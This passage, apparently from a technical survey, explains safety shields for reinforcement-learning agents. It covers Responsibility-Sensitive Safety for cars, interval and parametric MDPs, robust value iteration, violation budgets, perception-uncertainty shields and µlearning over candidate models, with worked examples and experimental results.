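The post-shield needs a list of the possible next states for each action and a fallback controller that can keep the system safe. The fallback takes over whenever the agent's action could lead to a state from which the fallback could no longer keep the system safe. This is enough for safety but can leave the agent stuck, so the shield also looks $N$ steps ahead. If the agent's plan may become unsafe within those steps, the shield simulates nearby moves, including its own corrections, and updates a temporary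 copy of the agent's estimates of how good each action is. The agent then uses this copy to choose its action.

In the experiments, an agent learned to cross a small grid and then faced a changed one. In one test, new obstacles blocked its usual path. In the other, a gate was closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps relative to the shortest safe path, averaged over six starting cells:

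| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate | Seconds per step with new obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrained on the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Shield that only stops the agent | Never arrives | 1.00 | – |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | Never arrives | 1.07 | – |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.76 |

The original agent collided in both tests without a shield. The simple shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been faster. Looking one step further ahead got the agent past the new obstacles, while a second extra step helped little and took about 50% more time.

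The online method can react to obstacles that the shield's designers didn't know about. A proof-based monitor only has to evaluate a formula at each step, but the formula covers only the kinds of motion in its model. Both methods depend on physical bounds. Jin and colleagues take the fallback controller as given, and their method doesn't predict moving obstacles. To guarantee safety around an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step, the shield would have to avoid every cell the obstacle could reach. That is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three, which is more than half of their larger, 7-by-7 grid.

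### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind for self-driving cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which presents the rules, argues that no car can rule out all accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, for example, can't stop the cars beside it from swerving into it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car is never to blame for an accident.

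For a car following another, the safe distance is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12A\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+A\rho)^2}{2B}-\frac{v_f^2}{2F},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $A$ is the rear car's strongest acceleration, $B$ its weakest braking, and $F$ the front car's strongest braking. The first three terms are the test from the braking rule, with the agent's action replaced by the worst one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the resulting rule in the same way as a shield: at a safe distance the car may accelerate or brake as it likes, and otherwise it must carry out a prescribed response.

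Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car drives at 10 m/s and can brake at only 2 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car needs 45 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of 20 m. At that distance, the cars would collide after about 1.4 seconds. The distance needed is 25 m. Prebet and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the other car can brake at least as hard as their own car does at its weakest.

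The larger dispute is about the parameter values. Koopman and colleagues take $B$ to be the least that the brakes can deliver. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines it as the minimum reasonable braking that a human driver would be likely to use, and calls for industry, standards bodies and regulators to agree on the number. A reasonable value isn't necessarily a worst case. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that can differ between cultures.

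Existing reference models differ in how hard they brake. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares one that brakes at 6 m/s² with another that reaches 7.59 m/s². From 20 m/s, their braking distances are about 33 m and 26 m. The engineering association IEEE has published a standard on which assumptions to make about other road users, and separate guidance on how to choose values for those assumptions.

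Hidden pedestrians are a harder case. According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), driving as if someone could step out from behind any obstacle is too defensive under RSS. One of its two conditions for clearing the car of responsibility is that the car's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. The paper objects that RSS mainly aims to exclude blame, and that excluding blame doesn't show the remaining risk is reasonable.

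No single set of values works well in all conditions. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (1 g is 9.81 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g, the distance is 40.5 m. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 m. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values based on average human driving could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

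Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry highway" and "possible ice on a hill", each with its own bounds and its own proof. The car switches between them using evidence such as temperature and maps. The proof within each region is as strict as before, but the car may misidentify the region it is in. Conditions can also change during a stop, so a region's bounds have to hold over the car's whole possible stopping distance. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop on a dry road. If the road turns to ice after 20 m and braking falls to 0.5 m/s², the car needs 220 m in total.

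## Interval models written by experts

A bound such as the weakest braking or the strongest inflow limits what can happen but does not specify how likely each outcome is. A probabilistic shield also needs probabilities, which experts seldom know exactly. For example, a technician may be confident that a robot falls on a wet ramp between 2% and 10% of the time but unable to choose a single number in that range.

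An interval MDP can represent this kind of knowledge. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower bound $\check P(s,a,s')$ and an upper bound $\hat P(s,a,s')$ instead of a single probability. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the model as the set of all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within the bounds. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), describes it as an efficiently solvable special case of an older, more general class. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* presents a model in that class that allows any finite list of linear inequalities on the probabilities, such as "a fall is at most half as likely as a skid". It recommends this form for statistical confidence limits and for statements of likelihood in ordinary language.

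### Which intervals are consistent

For each state and action, the intervals must leave room for at least one probability distribution:

$$\sum_{s'}\check P(s,a,s')\leq 1\leq\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s').$$

If an expert gives success a probability of 0.95 to 0.99 and failure a probability of 0.10 to 0.20, the lower bounds add up to 1.05, so no model can satisfy both intervals.

Consistent intervals can still contain impossible values. Suppose the probability of success has the interval 0.65 to 0.95 and the probability of failure has 0.10 to 0.30. Because the two must sum to 1, the probability of success can only lie between 0.70 and 0.90. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* trims its intervals in this way before using them. Trimming removes no model from the set, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

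Intervals can also come from merging states. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, use the smallest and largest probability among the merged states as the two bounds. Their algorithm merges states only if these probabilities differ by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$, so no interval is wider than $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ permits a smaller model. Finding the smallest model is computationally hard, so the algorithm groups states greedily. Dean, Givan and Leach had tried it only on toy problems.

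### Finding the worst model

A robust shield evaluates each action under the worst model within the intervals. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_h(s)$ be the highest probability of avoiding a violation for $h$ steps that the agent can guarantee. Unsafe states always have the value 0, and safe states start with $V_0(s)=1$. Robust value iteration then repeats

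$$\sigma_h(s,a)=\min_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,V_{h-1}(s'),\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a\sigma_h(s,a).$$

The shield allows $a$ if $\sigma_h(s,a)\geq\lambda$. An optimistic shield uses the same rule with a maximum over $\mu$ instead of a minimum. The package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) computes both quantities, under the names pessimistic and optimistic probability.

The minimum looks hard to find, since infinitely many distributions fit the intervals. But Dean and colleagues observe that it depends only on how the next states rank by value:

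1. Give every next state its lower bound.
2. Add the remaining probability to the next state with the lowest value until it reaches its upper bound.
3. Continue with the second-lowest, and so on, until the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an action can end in a fall (value 0), a skid (value 0.8) or a normal step (value 1), with probability intervals of 0.02 to 0.10, 0.05 to 0.30 and 0.65 to 0.90. The lower bounds add up to 0.72, which leaves 0.28 to distribute. For the worst case, the program assigns this remainder to the lowest-value outcomes first. The fall gets 0.08, which brings it to its upper bound, and the skid gets the other 0.20. The normal step stays at 0.65, so the worst-case value is $0.25\times 0.8+0.65=0.85$. For the best case, the program starts with the highest-value outcome and gets $0.90+0.08\times 0.8=0.964$.

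This procedure handles each state and action separately, so it allows a different worst case in each. The result can be too pessimistic if several probabilities depend on one cause, such as the same ice. The next section covers models that account for these shared causes, which are much harder to solve in general.

The same method also works without a time limit. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, prove that when the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a set of states, the iteration converges in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model. To provide a stopping rule, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes one sequence of values from below and another from above, and the gap between them bounds the remaining error. The direction of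 the error matters for a shield because the iteration described earlier starts by treating every safe state as safe forever, so stopping it early overstates long-run safety.

### Advance or detour

Suppose a robot has to complete five steps, and at each one it can either advance over a wet ramp or take a detour. Experts estimate that "advance" fails with probability 0.02 to 0.10 and "detour" with probability 0.01 to 0.03. A failure is a violation, and otherwise the robot faces the same choice again. The probabilities of completing all five steps safely are:

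| Behaviour | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Always detour | $0.97^5=0.859$ | $0.99^5=0.951$ |
| Advance once, then detour | $0.90\times0.97^4=0.797$ | $0.98\times0.99^4=0.941$ |
| Always advance | $0.90^5=0.590$ | $0.98^5=0.904$ |

With a limit of $\lambda=0.85$, the robust shield allows only the detour at the first step, while the optimistic shield allows both actions. If the true probabilities are the worst in the intervals and the robot advances every time, it completes the five steps safely 59% of the time.

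The robust shield may be blocking a harmless action. If "advance" really fails with probability 0.03 and "detour" with 0.02, advancing once and taking the detour for the other four steps is safe with probability $0.97\times0.98^4=0.895$. The shield will allow this if the experts can lower the upper bound for "advance" from 0.10 to just under 0.04. If they can also lower the bound for "detour" from 0.03 to 0.02, an upper bound of 0.078 for "advance" is enough. So whether the shield allows an action can depend on the bounds for a different action.

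Any action the robust shield allows meets the limit in every model within the intervals, and any action the optimistic shield blocks violates it in all of them. Better information can change the decision only for actions on which the shields disagree, such as "advance" here.

Raising the limit to 0.86 would leave the robust shield with no acceptable action, since even taking a detour every time guarantees only 0.859. The optimistic shield would still allow every action.

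### Intervals that include zero

An interval from 0 to 0.01 allows a transition to be either rare or impossible, so the interval MDP doesn't fix a single transition graph.

Suppose a robot waits below a cliff, and at each step a rock hits it with a probability between 0 and 0.01. Over 100 steps, its chance of staying safe lies between $0.99^{100}=0.37$ and 1. Without a time limit, its chance of staying safe is 1 if the true probability of a hit is zero, and 0 otherwise. An interval from 0.001 to 0.01 would remove this ambiguity, because a rock would then eventually hit the robot in every model.

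Some algorithms therefore exclude such intervals. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents its method for models with constant support, where the same transitions are possible whichever probabilities apply. The method first merges sets of states in which the agent can stay forever, and in the rock example it is unclear whether the waiting place is such a set.

If a transition's interval includes zero, a cautious designer of an absolute shield should treat a dangerous transition as possible and a helpful one, such as a door opening, as impossible.

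Observations alone can't show that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a probability from a number of trials with a chosen error rate $\tau$. If an outcome never occurs in $n$ trials, its upper bound is $1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$, which is still above zero. They therefore let the designer assume a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every transition that exists, a value that has to come from an expert. If the lower bounds of the observed outcomes add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, too little probability remains for another outcome. With $\tau=0.0001$ and the same outcome every time, this takes 94 trials for $p_{\min}=0.1$ and 986 for $p_{\min}=0.01$.

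### A budget for violations

The rule $\sigma_h(s,a)\geq\lambda$ applies to each decision separately, so it has the weakness described earlier for probabilistic shields. With $\lambda=0.79$, the rule allows the robot to advance at the first step, because 0.797 is above the limit. It also allows the robot to advance at every later step, and if the robot does so, the worst-case safety is 0.59.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this with a violation budget, the probability of violating the requirement that the agent may still use up. Their shield extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which needs exact probabilities, to sets of probabilities. It works as follows, where $s$ includes the state of the requirement automaton:

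1. Before learning, compute a bound $\beta(s)$ on the worst-case probability of a violation from $s$ if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The bound is 1 after a violation. It need not be exact, as long as it satisfies
$$\min_a\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\beta(s')\leq\beta(s)$$
in every other state.
2. Start with a budget $y=p$, the total violation probability that the designer tolerates. This requires $\beta(s_{\text{init}})\leq p$. Otherwise there is no shield.
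3. At each step, let the agent choose an action $a$ and a budget $v(s')\geq\beta(s')$ for each possible next state. Accept the choice only if
$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\leq y.$$
4. When the system reaches $s'$, continue with the budget $v(s')$.

In the robot example, a limit of 0.79 gives a starting budget of 0.21. Advancing can use 0.10 immediately, so the budget $v$ for the remaining four steps must satisfy $0.10+0.90\,v\leq0.21$, or $v\leq0.122$. Four detours need 0.115, so the shield accepts the advance. A second advance would need $0.10+0.90\times0.087=0.179$, which is above 0.122, so the shield rejects it. The robot can choose when to advance, but it can be sure of only one advance.

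The agent may also randomise between actions, and the inequality then applies to the average. Under the stricter budget of 0.15 (a limit of 0.85), the robot can't choose "advance" with certainty, but it can choose it at the first step with a probability of up to about 14% and otherwise take the detour.

The agent always has a permitted choice, since the safest action with the budgets $v=\beta$ always passes. The shield is also sound, because the budget limits the worst-case probability of a later violation at every step, so no policy that follows the shield can have a violation probability above $p$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this even when the real system has infinitely many states, provided that the shield works on a finite safety abstraction that passes their test for merging states. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals if they come from data, but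 depends on whether the intervals are correct if an expert wrote them.

Choosing a budget for every next state would be cumbersome for a learning algorithm, so the implementation sets the budgets automatically. It adds the same margin to $\beta(s')$ for every next state, as large as the current budget allows. If the agent's choice of actions fails even without a margin, the shield replaces it with a safe one computed in advance.

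### How much reward the shield can cost

If $\beta$ is exact, the shield permits every policy that is safe in all models, apart from a complication caused by merged states. If $\beta$ is too high by up to $e$ somewhere, the shield may exclude good policies. When total rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most

$$2B\cdot\frac{e}{e+p-\beta(s_{\text{init}})}.$$

The denominator contains the difference between the tolerated risk and the lowest risk the agent can guarantee, which is 0.141 in the robot example. With $e=0.001$, the bound on the loss is about $0.2B$ for $p=0.15$ and about $0.03B$ for $p=0.21$.

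However, the near-optimality proof assumes that the history of merged states and actions determines the real history. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a system conditionally deterministic.

Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms, $x_1$ or $x_2$, with equal probability. In both, a risky action causes a violation with probability 0.2 and a safe action never does, so the shield can merge the rooms without error in the risks. Only the risky action in $x_1$ earns a reward, and the tolerated risk is 0.1. The best policy takes the risky action in $x_1$ and the safe one in $x_2$, for a total risk of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. But the shield limits the risk to 0.1 in each room, so the agent can take the risky action in $x_1$ only half the time and earns half as much as under the best policy.

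This restriction is justified because the shield's model doesn't contain the probability of each room. If the agent started in $x_1$ 90% of the time, the policy's total risk would be 0.18.

The Pac-Man game satisfies the condition even if the safety model omits the coins, because the player's past positions determine which coins are gone. A system generally doesn't satisfy it if the omitted variables change at random.

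For a model learned from data, the possible loss also depends on the maximum distance $\eta$ between its distributions and the true ones. With discounted rewards, the loss approaches that of a shield with exact probabilities as $\eta$ shrinks. Without discounting, the model must also have a fixed transition graph, and the formula multiplies $\eta$ by a bound on how long it takes until the requirement can no longer change status. The paper's general value for this bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and is already $10^{11}$ with 10 states and a probability parameter of 0.1. This version of the theorem therefore shows that the shield improves in the limit, but not how good it is with realistic amounts of data.

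### Six tests with sampled probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two variants of each of three environments:

| Environment | Requirement | Required probability | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
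| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid with bombs, alternative | After a bomb, spend two steps in a row with a medic, starting within 10 steps | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

In each environment, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every state and action, and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. One version of their shield was given the transition graph in advance, while the other was given only $p_{\min}$ and had to learn the graph. They compared both versions with a shield that used the exact probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as point estimates.

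Both robust shields met the required safety probability wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, the agents earned less reward and were much safer than required. With more samples, the intervals narrowed and their results approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

With too few samples, a robust shield sometimes did not exist. In slippery Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no behaviour met the required probability in the worst case, just as the robot had no acceptable action with a limit of 0.86. The version that had to learn the graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could rule out unseen transitions.

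Shields based on point estimates could always be built, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required safety probability. In Pac-Man, they missed it while earning high rewards. This can happen because a small sample may contain no failures even when an action is risky. If an action fails 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance of observing no failure in 10 trials, which gives a point estimate of zero. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 0.31, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be useful.

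The safety measurements are fairly coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so one violation changes the result by almost 7 percentage points, though the researchers averaged over three training runs. The reward results also include one task that the near-optimality theorem doesn't cover. The alternative streaming task leaves a randomly changing data buffer out of the safety model, so it isn't conditionally deterministic, as the theorem requires.

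### Fixed lists of allowed actions

A fixed list of allowed actions for each state is simpler than a violation budget, which requires the shield to track a number and the agent to work with a changing set of options. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2026) compute the longest such lists for which the agent meets the requirement whichever listed actions it chooses, under every model within the intervals.

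They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the list for state $s$ includes action $a$ and 0 otherwise, and the program maximises the sum of these variables. Another variable $x_s$ is a lower bound on the probability of success from $s$. For every listed action, the program requires

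$$x_s\leq\min_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

One encoding of the minimum lists every extreme distribution within the intervals, and the number of these distributions can grow exponentially with the number of next states. The other uses linear-programming duality to replace the minimum with extra variables, whose number grows only linearly.

In their example, a robot can reach its goal with one fast action or two medium ones. The fast action succeeds with probability 0.78, and every probability may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a required success probability of 0.65, only the fast action is acceptable. Two medium actions are more likely to reach the goal at the nominal probabilities, but both must succeed, so the uncertainty counts twice. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 makes both the fast and medium actions acceptable.

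The table gives the share of available actions that the lists retained in states with a real choice. A single policy keeps exactly one action per state and serves as a comparison. The times are for the faster of the two encodings:

| Task | States | Single policy | Longest lists | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 328 to 640 | 25–26% | 98–99% | 4 to 6 seconds |
| Vehicle navigation | 279 to 567 | 33% | 97% | 0.6 seconds to 43 minutes |
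| Obstacle navigation | 11,336 to 113,036 | 24% | 67–74% | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Warehouse | 2,762 to 11,012 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Under 1 second |

The number of states does not predict difficulty well. The largest obstacle model has 113,036 states but only 113,124 yes-or-no decisions, so almost every state has only one action. The vehicle model with 567 states has 1,543 decisions and took 43 minutes.

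Fixed lists also give the agent less freedom than a budget does. If the robot in the earlier example must be safe with probability 0.79, a list can include "advance" at only one of the five steps, and the designer must choose that step beforehand. If the list included it at two steps, the robot could advance at both, and its worst-case safety would be $0.90^2\times0.97^3=0.739$. With a budget, the robot can choose the step.

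### Intervals for perception errors

Sometimes designers know how a system moves but not how often its sensors are wrong. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* handles this case by using an interval for the probability of each observation in each state. Its shield starts from a list of safe actions for each state. It also tracks a belief, which is the probability of being in each state given the observations so far. Because the error rates are uncertain, many beliefs can fit the same observations. The shield allows an action only if all of these beliefs give a probability of at least $b$ that the action is on the true state's list.

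Suppose an aircraft is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. A camera then produces an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest with the least favourable values,

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=0.54,$$

and highest with the most favourable ones, which give 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it for $b=0.5$ and blocks it for $b=0.6$.

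Tracking the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes infeasible, so the shield uses linear programs to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of each state. These bounds may include beliefs that can't occur, which makes the shield more cautious but not less safe. If each listed action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least $g$, the probability of remaining safe for $H$ steps is at least $(bg)^H$. With $g=1$ and $b=0.95$, the strictest threshold in the experiments, this guarantee falls to 36% after 20 steps.

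The experiments included TaxiNet, the aircraft benchmark, and a grid in which 50 states produce only three different observations. A run could fail, end safely, or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed and got stuck at each shield's safest setting. "Random" means that the experimenters drew the error rates at random from the intervals, and "adversarial" means that they searched for rates that caused many failures:

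| Shield | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, adversarial | Grid, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates of error rates | 35.5 / 15.5 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 16 / 52 |
| Bounds on all beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 27.0 / 34.5 | 6 / 80 |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 34.5 / 22.0 | 8 / 86 |

Of these three shields, the one that bounded all beliefs had the fewest failures, but only 14% of its runs on the grid ended safely, compared with 32% for the shield that used point estimates. A shield that used only the latest observation failed in 8.5% of the random TaxiNet runs and got stuck in all the others.

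The bounds took too long to compute for the two larger benchmarks, which had 82 and 344 states. In the 82-state benchmark, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations nearly identified the state, and all the feasible shields kept 97% to 99% of runs safe. In the 344-state benchmark, a rover had to infer its fuel level from its history. Sampling beliefs there prevented every failure at its safest setting, but with random error rates every run got stuck. The shield that used only the latest observation kept about 97% of runs safe at a low threshold.

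## Unknown parameters and sets of candidate models

Interval models do not represent causes that several probabilities share, such as ice that makes a robot's wheels slip about equally often at every icy spot. A parametric MDP can, because its transition probabilities are formulas in a few unknown parameters, and the same parameter can appear in many states. If $p$ is the probability of slipping, a move at any icy spot fails with probability $p$ and succeeds with probability $1-p$. Assigning a value to each parameter gives an ordinary MDP. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, call a set of these assignments a region. A designer who writes a parametric seed model therefore supplies the formulas and a region, usually a range for each parameter.

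### What shared parameters add

Suppose an icy path runs past a pit, and a robot on the path slips with probability $p$ at each step. If the robot slips at the first step, it slides into line with the pit. If it slips again at the second step, it slides past the pit, and otherwise it drives in. The probability of harm is therefore $p(1-p)$. Experts believe that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

In the parametric model, the risk is highest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25. An interval model has separate ranges for the slip in one state and the lack of a slip in the next, so both probabilities can be as high as 0.8. Its worst case is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which would require very slippery ice at the first step and much better grip at the second. With a limit of 0.3, a shield based on intervals blocks the path, while one based on the parametric model allows it. Even if the experts narrow the range of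 $p$ to between 0.45 and 0.55, the interval model's worst case is $0.55^2=0.3025$, still just above the limit.

Sharing a parameter helps only if changing its value raises the risk in one place and lowers it in another. If the robot fell into the pit after two slips in a row, the risk would be $p^2$, and both models would give 0.64.

Using one parameter for both icy spots is also a stronger assumption than giving each spot its own interval. If someone has salted the second spot but not the first, the two slip probabilities differ and the real risk can exceed 0.25, so the designer needs a second parameter.

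### Checking a whole region

A region contains infinitely many MDPs, so a program can't check them one by one. For small models, it can derive a formula for the risk, such as $p(1-p)$, and find its maximum. These formulas quickly become unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, avoid them with a method they call parameter lifting:

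1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter. The copies can take different values, so the new model allows everything the old one did and more.
2. Consider only the lowest and highest value of each copy. If all the other copies are fixed, the probability of harm either never rises or never falls as the remaining one increases, so the worst case is at one end of its range. This holds as long as no formula contains a power such as $p^2$.
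3. Let an opponent choose between these extreme values in each state. With $k$ parameters in a state, the opponent has $2^k$ options. A parametric MDP thus becomes a game between the agent and the opponent, with ordinary numbers as probabilities.
4. Solve the game. If the highest risk is within the limit, the whole region is safe. If even the lowest risk is above the limit, the whole region is unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the procedure for each piece.

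In the pit example, the first pass gives a bound of 0.64, the same as the interval model. But on a piece of the region from $a$ to $b$, the bound is $b(1-a)$, which improves as the piece shrinks. Splitting the range of $p$ in half gives 0.40 for both pieces. Splitting it into quarters gives 0.28 for the outer two and 0.325 for the inner two. Splitting the inner quarters once more lowers their bounds to at most 0.2875. After 11 checks, the program has proved that the risk is below 0.3 for every value of $p$.

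A limit closer to the true maximum requires more splits. With a limit of 0.26, the pieces around $p=0.5$ can be at most about 0.02 wide, and with a limit of exactly 0.25, no number of splits is enough.

Splitting the parameter region needs extra care when the agent has a choice. Suppose a room's left exit is fatal with probability $p$ and its right exit with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The left exit has a risk of at most 0.5 in the lower half of this region, and the right exit does in the upper half. But an agent that doesn't know $p$ faces a risk of up to 0.8 at either exit. The designer therefore has to fix one escape plan and check it on every piece, rather than rely on a different plan for each.

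### What the check costs

Quatmann and colleagues tested parameter lifting with a time limit of one hour. The program had to classify at least 95% of the parameter space as safe or unsafe. These are the faster of two times for each model:

| Model | States | Parameters | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds protocol (no actions) | 45 million | 2 | 119 | 49 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, large | 1.3 million | 2 | 37 | 27 minutes |
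| Semi-autonomous vehicle, small | 379 | 2 | 162 | Under 1 second |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, small | 379 | 4 | 621,175 | 15 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, medium | 1,850 | 4 | – | Over 1 hour |

The number of parameters matters far more than the number of states. A program that halves the range of every parameter splits one piece into 4 if there are two parameters and 16 if there are four.

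Part of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. According to Jansen and colleagues, deciding whether some value in a region meets a limit is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. For interval models without actions, the corresponding check takes only polynomial time.

In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of splits by merging steps that depend on the same parameter. In the pit example, merging the two steps gives a single transition with probability $p(1-p)$, which ranges from 0.16 to 0.25. One check is then enough. Their own example adds a second parameter $q$. The true maximum is 17.5%, while separate intervals give 29.4%. Proving a limit of 20% takes at least six checks without merging and one with it. Merging also let them analyse, within seconds, some models with up to 100 parameters that the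 older method couldn't handle.

The new method also accepts ranges that include zero, where a transition may disappear, and parameters that take only whole-number values. The older method requires the transition graph to stay the same for every value in the region. Because the new method covers only models without actions, a designer can use it to check a fixed escape plan but not to find one.

A designer may also accept a guarantee that doesn't cover the worst case. Suppose a company uses its robots on many floors, each with its own $p$. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, assume that the parameters come from an unknown probability distribution. They sample environments, learn an interval MDP for each, and compute a policy from these models. They then bound, with a chosen confidence, the probability that the policy falls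 short of a given performance level in a new environment. This lets the designer ignore very rare floors, but a robot that has to work on one of them has no guarantee.

### Seeds made of several models

Sometimes the equations themselves are unknown, not just their parameters. For instance, a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step into the road, and the two cases need different equations. The seed can then be a list of candidate models. If the candidates are MDPs with the same states and actions, the list is a multi-environment MDP.

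Finding the best behaviour for a set of candidate models is hard because the agent can learn which candidate is true while it acts. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) calls a state "revealed" if it shows which candidate is true. Once the agent reaches such a state, it can ignore the other candidates. The right action can therefore depend on what the agent has already seen. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 in every candidate is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

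Fulton and Platzer use a simpler rule, which they call model update learning, or µlearning:

1. Start with a finite set of candidate models. Each has a proven controller and the two runtime checks described earlier, a controller monitor for proposed actions and a model monitor for observed motion.
2. After each step, delete every candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed motion.
3. Offer the agent only those actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept.
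4. Let the learning algorithm pick one of these actions, carry it out and learn from the reward. Then go back to step 2.

The car from the braking-rule example is 65 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Its braking strength could be 5 or 4 m/s², and there is one candidate model for each. Only the 4 m/s² candidate requires the car to brake at once, but the agent must satisfy both, so it brakes. If the car's speed is 15 m/s one second later, the agent can rule out the 4 m/s² candidate.

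The car is now 47.5 m from the obstacle. Under the remaining candidate, accelerating at 2 m/s² requires a gap of 44.9 m, so the shield allows it. The shield would have blocked this action if the deleted candidate were still in the set, because that candidate requires 52.1 m.

Keeping the same speed would have given no information about the brakes. An agent with plenty of room might never brake, and the shield would then remain too cautious. The active version of µlearning avoids this by comparing the candidates' predictions. With a chosen probability, it requires an action that can rule out at least one candidate, such as braking while the obstacle is still far away. It selects these actions only from those that are safe under every remaining candidate.

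### When µlearning is safe and when it finds the true model

Fulton and Platzer prove by induction that if the initial set contains an accurate model, the system never reaches an unsafe state, even while it learns. Real motion always passes the accurate model's monitor, so the algorithm never deletes that model. Every action must therefore also pass that model's controller monitor, and the model's safety proof then shows that the next state is safe. The other candidates can be arbitrarily wrong, since they can only forbid more actions.

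The theorem also requires that all the remaining candidates always have at least one acceptable action in common. No such action exists if, for example, the only acceptable action is a swerve to the left under one candidate and a swerve to the right under another. The theorem also gives no guarantee if none of the candidates is accurate.

The algorithm can be safe without finding the true model, but it may need to find it to be permissive. Fulton and Platzer prove that the active version eventually deletes every wrong candidate with probability 1. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that for each wrong candidate, every state has an action that is safe under all candidates and shows that candidate to be wrong.

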